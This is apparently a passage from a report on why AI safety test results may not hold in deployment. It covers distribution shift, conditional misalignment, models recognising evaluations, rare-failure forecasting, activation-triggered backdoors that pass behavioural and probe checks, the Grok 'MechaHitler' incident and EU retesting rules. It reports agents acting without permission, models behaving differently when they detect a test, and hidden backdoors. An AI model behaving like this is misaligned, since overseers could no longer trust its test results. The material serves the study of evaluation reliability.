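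For the coding agent that changed file permissions without asking, the "permission denied" message was 20 times as common on the customer's system as on the tester's, so M is 20. The unauthorised changes increased by the same factor, which is the most the rule allows. Ratios multiply over a run, so if the message could appear twice, independently, M would be 400.

If users supply any context that the test could never draw, T(c) is zero and M is infinite. The tested rate alone then sets no limit on the overall failure rate in use, but a tester who knows how common such contexts are can still set one. If these contexts make up 2% of use, they can add at most 2 percentage points to the failure rate, even if the model fails in all of them. With M at 4 for all other contexts, the limit would be 2.4%.

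The rule also lets us calculate how much more testing a shift in distribution requires. When M is 4, an outcome with a 1% probability in use has a probability of at least 0.25% in the test. With two categories, GenCtrl's bound then requires about 1,470 samples instead of the 370 it requires without a shift.

These calculations are reliable only if the categories are well chosen. Nearly every real conversation is unique, so M would be infinite if testers calculated it from exact texts. They have to group contexts and assume that, within each group, the test contexts are representative of those in use. The group "coding tasks" works badly if the model behaves differently when someone requests a particular answer format. The following studies found differences of this kind.

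### When a new fact reverses the right answer

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether models that choose the safe action on a benchmark change their answer when circumstances change. They took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from the safety benchmark PacifAIst and added a short update to each that made the originally correct choice harmful. For example, leaving a running process alone may normally be right, but not if the process is maliciously encrypting a company's files.

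The twelve models kept their original answers after the update on an average of 32.4% of the dilemmas they had first got right. The table gives the results for six of these models on the dilemmas about dividing scarce resources.

| Model | Correct before the update | Kept that answer after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.6% | 13.7% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 91.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 25.6% |
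| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 90.0% |

All twelve models scored above 90% on these dilemmas before the update, so a buyer comparing those scores would have had little reason to prefer one over another. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest score before the update and still kept the outdated answer about half the time after it.

Part of the problem is that the models have difficulty with updates in general. On everyday commonsense questions altered in the same way, they kept their original answers 15.1% of the time. But most of them did noticeably worse on the safety dilemmas, and missing the update was usually not the reason. When Choi and Kwon examined 121 failures in which the models answered in their own words, ten of the eleven models acknowledged the new information every time. In 76% of the failures, the model rejected that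 kind of action regardless of the circumstances. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, acknowledged the update in only 59% of its failures and may not have been capable enough.

A low score on this test doesn't always mean the model is at fault. Some models rejected the update as fabricated or manipulative, and an agent that believed every such message would be easy to trick. Human reviewers judged 94.3% of a sample of the altered items valid, so a few of the apparent failures may be due to faulty questions.

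Safeguards in the harness can have the same blind spot. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 agent scenarios in which following the usual rule would lead to disaster. Standard filters that check only the proposed action caught none of the mistakes. A validator that also checked the situation caught all 24 and raised no false alarms, though the set was small.

### Misbehavior that depends on a cue

A model can also behave well on standard tests because its developer's repairs worked only in contexts like those tests. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it behave badly in general, for example by giving dangerous medical advice or praising Nazis. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three ways of preventing it and found that, with all three, the model could still behave badly when a certain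 cue was present.

One method is to dilute the bad training examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as a Python string, those trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

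In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. It then gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to the eight standard questions, which puts an upper limit of about 0.4% on its failure rate for those questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The fishing question had no chance of being included in the test, so M is infinite.

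Further training on good examples worked better. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. This was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, so the repair had mostly worked, but standard tests made it look more complete than it was.

In the third method, inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on the bad examples with a system prompt that makes the behavior seem acceptable or expected, then leaves the prompt out when the model goes into use. Dubiński and colleagues used the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" while training GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without a system prompt, most of the models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler. But on questions in the training format, even an instruction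 never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back, though the rates varied widely between training runs.

Dubiński and colleagues show that a cue can be something ordinary users type every day. They created these models deliberately, so their results don't measure how common such cues are in commercial products. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four models on aligned examples increased misalignment in related areas, mostly without changing results on broader alignment tests.

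### When models recognise a test

A model's behavior can also depend on signs that someone is testing it. In June 2025, The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covered a study in which nine models classified 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, where guessing would score 0.5. Later that year, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the model showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in its developer's evaluations, much more than earlier models.

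More recent figures are far higher, though they come from a different kind of test. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test called "Respect warnings" and in similar real tasks from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

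The six models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap to what the models thought the test was measuring. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for an attack. The test tasks only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

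The transfer rule gives a rough idea of how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests as tests and mistakes 14% of real tasks for tests, both near the middle of the reported ranges. Contexts it doesn't take for tests make up 30% of the evaluation and 86% of use, so M is at least 0.86/0.30, or about 2.9, even if everything else matches. If the model recognised every test, M would be infinite.

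Results differ on how strongly recognition affects behavior in the other studies reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements raised the refusal rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated reduced covert actions. The effect probably varies between models and tasks, so testers would have to measure it in each case.

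Developers can't tell how often a model recognises a test just by counting how often it mentions one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate was 12.5% for Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Opus 4.6. A developer looking only at spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

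### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from a passed evaluation if they measure how close each prompt came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a certain harmful output, then examined how the highest probability increased with the number of prompts.

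In the forecasts that worked well, −log p for the worst prompt, where p is its chance of producing the behavior, shrank by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grew tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance, so that −log₁₀ p halves from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a 1% chance and the worst of 100,000 a 10% chance. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have seen the behavior.

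Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect the pattern under fairly general conditions. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for this kind of forecast, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

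Each forecast comes from a line fitted to ten points, so it is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular products handle billions of requests a day.

Measuring p is also difficult. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed directly from the model's scores but leaves out every other wording. Angell and colleagues developed a way to cover all harmful answers. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful behavior, sample answers from the copy, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful answer with a probability of 0.01% in the original and 20% in the copy counts as 0.0005 of a failure each time it appears.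 This method applies the transfer rule's reweighting to outputs instead of contexts, and it has the same condition, that the copy must be able to produce every harmful answer the original can.

Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method requires access to the model's weights. They also used it to measure how much wording matters. Another model rephrased each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rephrasing most likely to produce one. A forecast therefore needs a test set that reflects the different ways people phrase the same question.

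Jones and colleagues assume that the test and real use draw prompts from the same distribution. A forecast based on 1,000 questions about road trips can predict the worst result from a million such questions, but not the worst result from questions about fishing trips.

### Tests built from real use

Developers can make test contexts more realistic by taking them from actual use, which brings M closer to 1 and leaves fewer artificial details for a model to recognise. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has built test scenarios from real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. Anthropic still thinks its researchers may underestimate how consistently its models recognise tests, so it doesn't rely on these tests alone.

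For an agent, a recording provides only part of the context. If the original agent read a file and the new one runs a search instead, the recording contains no search result, so the tester has to simulate one. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated results can reveal that a scenario is artificial, even when the conversation came from a real user. Newer models are also better at detecting these inconsistencies, so they may recognize a test as artificial when earlier models did not.

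Past use is also an imperfect guide to future use. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to a model, and that people try new things when a model becomes capable of them. A company that releases its first reliable coding agent has no record of how customers use one. A limited release can provide that record, but early customers may not be typical of later ones.

### Looking inside the model

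If test conversations can be misleading, testers might look for the cause of bad behavior in a model's activations. Transformer reports that Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found features associated with fake or suspicious content, which became active in some of the test scenarios. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's improvement, which it could not have established from the original test scores.

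Detecting recognition in an individual conversation is harder. To test whether current methods can do it, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model whose recognition they could check. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it classified the interaction as an evaluation, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. When a system prompt identified it as a model that does this, it added the sign to 99.7% of answers on a general-knowledge exam and 14.8% of answers in real users' conversations. The sign appeared in only 5.0% of its answers to a set of harmful requests, but in 94.3% when the system prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation.

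Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations earlier in the conversation, using three families of methods they had developed on the original model. None of the methods predicted it reliably. The researchers consider this an easy case, because the model was responding to conspicuous cues. However, the special training may have changed how the model represents evaluations, so the methods might work better on an ordinary model.

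A clean result from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, can also be misleading. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained altered versions of three small chatbots to refuse harmful requests as the originals did, but to comply when someone added a small, fixed vector to their activations at a middle layer. The altered models passed the same behavioral tests as the originals. A probe trained on the originals to distinguish refusals from harmful answers gave almost identical scores on both.

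More active tests revealed a difference between the altered models and the originals. When the researchers searched for small changes to the activations that would make the models comply, they succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts for the altered models and 3% to 48% for the originals. Random changes of the same size worked on at most 12%. Harmful fine-tuning brought the altered models to 80% compliance within five steps, compared with 10 to 25 for the originals.

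Jiang and colleagues offer this as proof that such models can exist, and don't claim that ordinary training produces them. Their results matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then alter the activations. A customer who can only send text to a company's server can't alter them, and there may be no prompt with the same effect, so a model that fails this kind of inspection may still be safe for that customer. A probe, like any behavioral test, covers only the contexts that the testers supply, so a model that passes one may still misbehave in other contexts.

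## When an unchanged model needs testing again

A test result can go out of date when the contexts a model is used in change, even if its weights stay the same. This happened in July 2025 to Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, it replied to some users who had typed @grok in a post with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point it called itself "MechaHitler".

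### An update upstream of the model

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) contains much of xAI's explanation, and the page *groks instructies* has the full text. xAI blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as "independent of the underlying language model". The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and added outdated instructions to the bot's context. xAI disabled the bot about 16 hours later.

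xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means taking parts of the instructions away and checking whether the behavior stops. It identified three lines. They told the bot that it was not afraid to offend people who are "politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to carry on in the manner of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. No other service that used its Grok models had the problem, which fits the explanation, since the update applied only to the bot on X.

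xAI is probably right about what changed, but "independent of the underlying language model" is too strong as an account of the posts, because the model's weights computed every reply. In the notation used earlier, xAI changed c in π_θ(a | c, g), and the behavior depends on c and θ together. The ablations suggest that Grok would not have behaved this way without the added lines. They don't show that every model would have done the same with them, and one with firmer defaults might have refused. Musk's own diagnosis, which Engadget quotes, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

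Other changes may have contributed. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. xAI doesn't mention this edit in its explanation or include data from the ablations.

xAI also described its usual testing. Before connecting a new version of a model to the bot, it tests the model alone and then tests the complete bot, with its system prompt and tools. New weights therefore trigger both rounds. xAI said it also evaluates changes to the bot before releasing them, but it did not explain why those checks missed this one. After deleting the instructions, it tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had caused trouble and added new checks before releases.

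A related problem arose because the web had changed. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet when someone asked for one. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said the searches had picked up a viral meme in which Grok called itself MechaHitler. A tester who asked the same question before the meme existed could not have found this fault. xAI dealt with it by adjusting the prompts.

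### Other ways a result goes out of date

The failure rate in use is Σ U(c) f(c), where U(c) is how often context c occurs and f(c) is the failure rate after that context. The outdated instructions and the meme both changed U by adding text to the context that was absent during testing. A new temperature setting or output filter changes f. After either kind of change, the tested rate may no longer apply.

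Falling prices can also make a capability test outdated. In the earlier example, a model had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the problem is dangerous and a criminal has $100 to spend, the chance of success is about 10% at $1 per attempt. If the price falls to 10 cents, the same $100 buys 1,000 attempts and the chance rises to 63%. The model's capability envelope for that budget has then grown, although nobody has changed the model or its harness.

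Better elicitation methods have a similar effect because they make good prompts easier to find. They can also show that the original estimate was too low when it was made.

### How rules define a change

In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input every time and does not change with use. This definition works well for a program that reads X-rays in a standard format. Whether it describes a chatbot depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole context, Grok was locked on July 8, apart from random sampling, because the same thread with the same hidden instructions would have produced the same reply. If the input is only what people post, Grok was not locked, because it gave different results for the same input. The definition also does not specify which inputs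 will arrive, and that was the problem in both of xAI's cases.

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The system must then undergo a new assessment, even if the same customer continues to use it (European Commission, *Article 43*).

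The EU AI Act can require a new assessment of a model whose weights haven't changed, because its definition of a substantial modification doesn't refer to weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives the examples of a change of operating system and a change of software architecture, either of which can leave the weights as they were. If a system continues to learn, changes to its weights don't count as a substantial modification as long as the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

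In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer's HR department uses a settings page to adjust how a program scores job applicants and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change, and it is unclear whether this counts as a substantial modification. To make such cases easier to judge, he suggests that official guidance list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks. His own list includes new tools, new data sources, revised system prompts and reconfigured filters, as well as retraining.

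Schnurr's hospital example shows what a rule about individual systems can miss. One program estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient. A second program monitors the patient on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarms, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The first program's vendor recalibrates it on newer data, following a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate. The second program, though unchanged, now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on, so it may perform worse. Probably neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

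These rules do not apply yet, because amendments agreed in 2026 postponed compliance for high-risk systems to late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. A recital in the amending text (Council of the EU, 2026) describes corrections to Article 43(3), on assessment procedures, but doesn't mention the rule on substantial modification in Article 43(4).

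### Rules for general-purpose models

An ordinary chatbot has no assessed purpose to compare a change against. The EU has a separate code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show compliance with the Act another way, and the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026.

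Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, come closer than the other rules to treating a frozen model as a family of policies. Under their Code, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include:

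- The model gains access to more tools, or to more computing power while it runs.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one is involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Evaluation methods improve materially, or it turns out that the earlier tests don't carry over to real use.

All of these can happen while the weights stay frozen. If the developer itself makes the change, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before release, though it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply. Giving an old model a powerful new tool could therefore require a new assessment before customers can use it.

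Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) have not changed. If a better evaluation method shows that a model is more capable than earlier tests found, the developer still has to update the report, even if the model is frozen and its harness is unchanged.

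According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each Model Report must include the system prompt and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's explanation would no longer hold. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what would make its tests outdated. For a bot like Grok, one such condition could be any new text that its software adds to every context.

The Code also specifies how thoroughly developers must test for dangerous abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods must be at least as good as the state of the art and must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. As methods and uses change, a test that met this standard one year may fall short the next.

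Company policies have included similar triggers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if those changes meant that the company's earlier reports no longer applied. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, called for a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A calendar rule like this works even if nobody notices a change, but six months is too long an interval to catch a fault that lasts 16 hours, as Grok's did.

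### How much to test again

If every edit to a prompt required months of testing, companies would be slow to fix mistakes. According to Schnurr, the EU's guide to product rules lets manufacturers of physical products skip tests on anything that a modification doesn't affect. With a language model, it is hard to know what a change leaves unaffected. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, an instruction about answer format greatly changed the answers to unrelated questions.

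A reasonable compromise is to run a short test after every change to the prompt, tools or filters, and a full one after larger changes. The Code already calls for developers to run lighter tests at chosen points, such as when more people get access or the model gets more computing power. A short test is enough to detect a frequent fault. If the added instructions had caused offensive replies in 2% of typical threads, 300 trial runs would have had a 99.8% chance of producing at least one, but they would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 threads.

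### What freezing makes possible

Freezing the weights makes these repeat tests easier to interpret. If a tester runs the same 300 cases before and after changing only the system prompt, and the results differ by more than random sampling can explain, the prompt must have caused the difference. Testing also doesn't change a frozen model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a continually learning model would also learn from its evaluations, and might become better at passing them without becoming safer.

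A frozen model can have a version label that always refers to the same weights. The Initiative gives the example of GPT-4-0613. But the label identifies only the weights, so a useful test report also needs version numbers for the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. During the Grok incident, the model's version label could have stayed the same while its behavior changed drastically.

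Investigators can also replay an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and the operator has kept the exact context it received. The operator can sample the next action from that context 1,000 times. If the agent chooses deletion 300 times, it is likely to do so again in the same situation. If it never does, the incident was probably a rare outcome. The operator can then remove one part of the context at a time to see which parts affect the choice, as xAI did with its instructions. Sampling only the next action doesn't require a simulated environment, but replaying the rest of the run does.

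To make a replay possible, the operator has to record the input the model received after the harness had added, cut or summarised anything. A log of the public posts would not have included Grok's extra instructions. The Code requires developers to report the inputs that contributed to a serious incident, as far as they know them, and to keep the documentation for at least five years. But detailed logs are a privacy risk because they can contain private conversations.

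Freezing also helps researchers who study how models work internally. The Initiative points out that existing methods assume that the model doesn't change, so researchers who had identified the features behind refusals would have to check after every update whether those features had survived. In a frozen model, the same context always produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. Researchers still have to examine many contexts, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the direction representing factual answers could reverse during a conversation.

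### When the tested function is lost

If the weights change during use, an exact record of the context may not be enough to reproduce an incident, because the model's output probabilities for that context may have changed since. The Initiative adds that investigators might be unable to tell whether the original training, later learning or both were responsible. It also warns that later learning could gradually overwrite a model's safety training, because the same weights hold both.

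An operator could get some of these benefits back by saving copies. A model with one trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes in a 16-bit format, so hourly copies would need 48 terabytes a day. A large company could afford this, at least if all users share one set of weights. Each copy would have a name, and investigators could replay an incident on the copy running at the time. But by the time testers finished a week-long evaluation of one copy, users would be talking to a model about 170 copies newer.

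The Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a new test whenever a model drifts too far from its tested state. A frozen model doesn't drift, so this rule would never require testing it again. For a model that does drift, testers could use the bound by Wu and colleagues to convert a limit on drift into a limit on how much average scores change, but they would have to estimate the drift from a sample of histories.

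### Keeping use close to what was tested

A company can limit the contexts its users can create instead of testing more of them. Microsoft did this in February 2023, soon after it released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In some long conversations, the chatbot had become hostile or declared its love for the user. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Within days, after users asked for longer chats, Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60.

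The chatbot in the earlier example starts with one-in-a-million odds of being rude. If each message adds 0.5 nats of evidence, a cap of five messages would keep those odds at about 1 to 82,000. But a user could still overturn the default by pasting a long document into one message, so the company would have to limit the length of the text as well.

A short session also discards useful context. Someone debugging a large program would have to re-explain it every few messages, and the model would lose any corrections they had made. If the harness carries over a summary to avoid this, it also carries over some of the evidence that the cap was supposed to remove.

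Limiting an agent's tools can rule out an action that the model would otherwise sometimes choose. The coding agent described earlier changed file permissions without asking in 5.4% of runs on the customer's system. If its harness blocked every way of changing permissions, that figure would be zero, whatever the weights. But blocking every way is difficult if the agent can write and run its own code. The agent also got the "permission denied" message in 18% of its runs, and a person might have to step in each time. Taking away tools or memory can also greatly reduce a model's performance, as the results from the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed.

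A company can also use a filter to reject requests unlike those in the test. In an earlier example, contexts that could never appear in the test made up 2% of use, and the upper limit on the failure rate was 2.4%. If a filter blocked 95% of those contexts, they would make up only about 0.1% of the remaining use, and the limit would fall to about 0.5%. If the filter also wrongly blocked 3% of ordinary requests, a company receiving a million requests a day would turn away about 29,000 legitimate ones daily.

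A written statement of purpose is easier to put in place than a filter, but it relies on customers to follow it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees, and HR staff begin using it to compare job candidates. He also points out that an agent with access to a company's systems may start contributing to high-risk decisions that nobody assigned to it. A company that relies on a stated purpose therefore needs to monitor what people use the model for.

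Developers can also relax limits gradually. The Code's safeguards include giving access only to vetted users at first and expanding it as monitoring results come in. OpenAI did something similar inside the company with its long-running model. Gradual access delays the benefits for everyone else, but developers can include the contexts seen in early use in the next round of tests.

The provider of a high-risk system has a similar choice when it plans its first assessment. It can assess a broad range of uses and planned changes, which costs more but allows for later updates. If it assesses only a narrow purpose to save money, a customer who wants to do more with the same model may have to pay for a new assessment.
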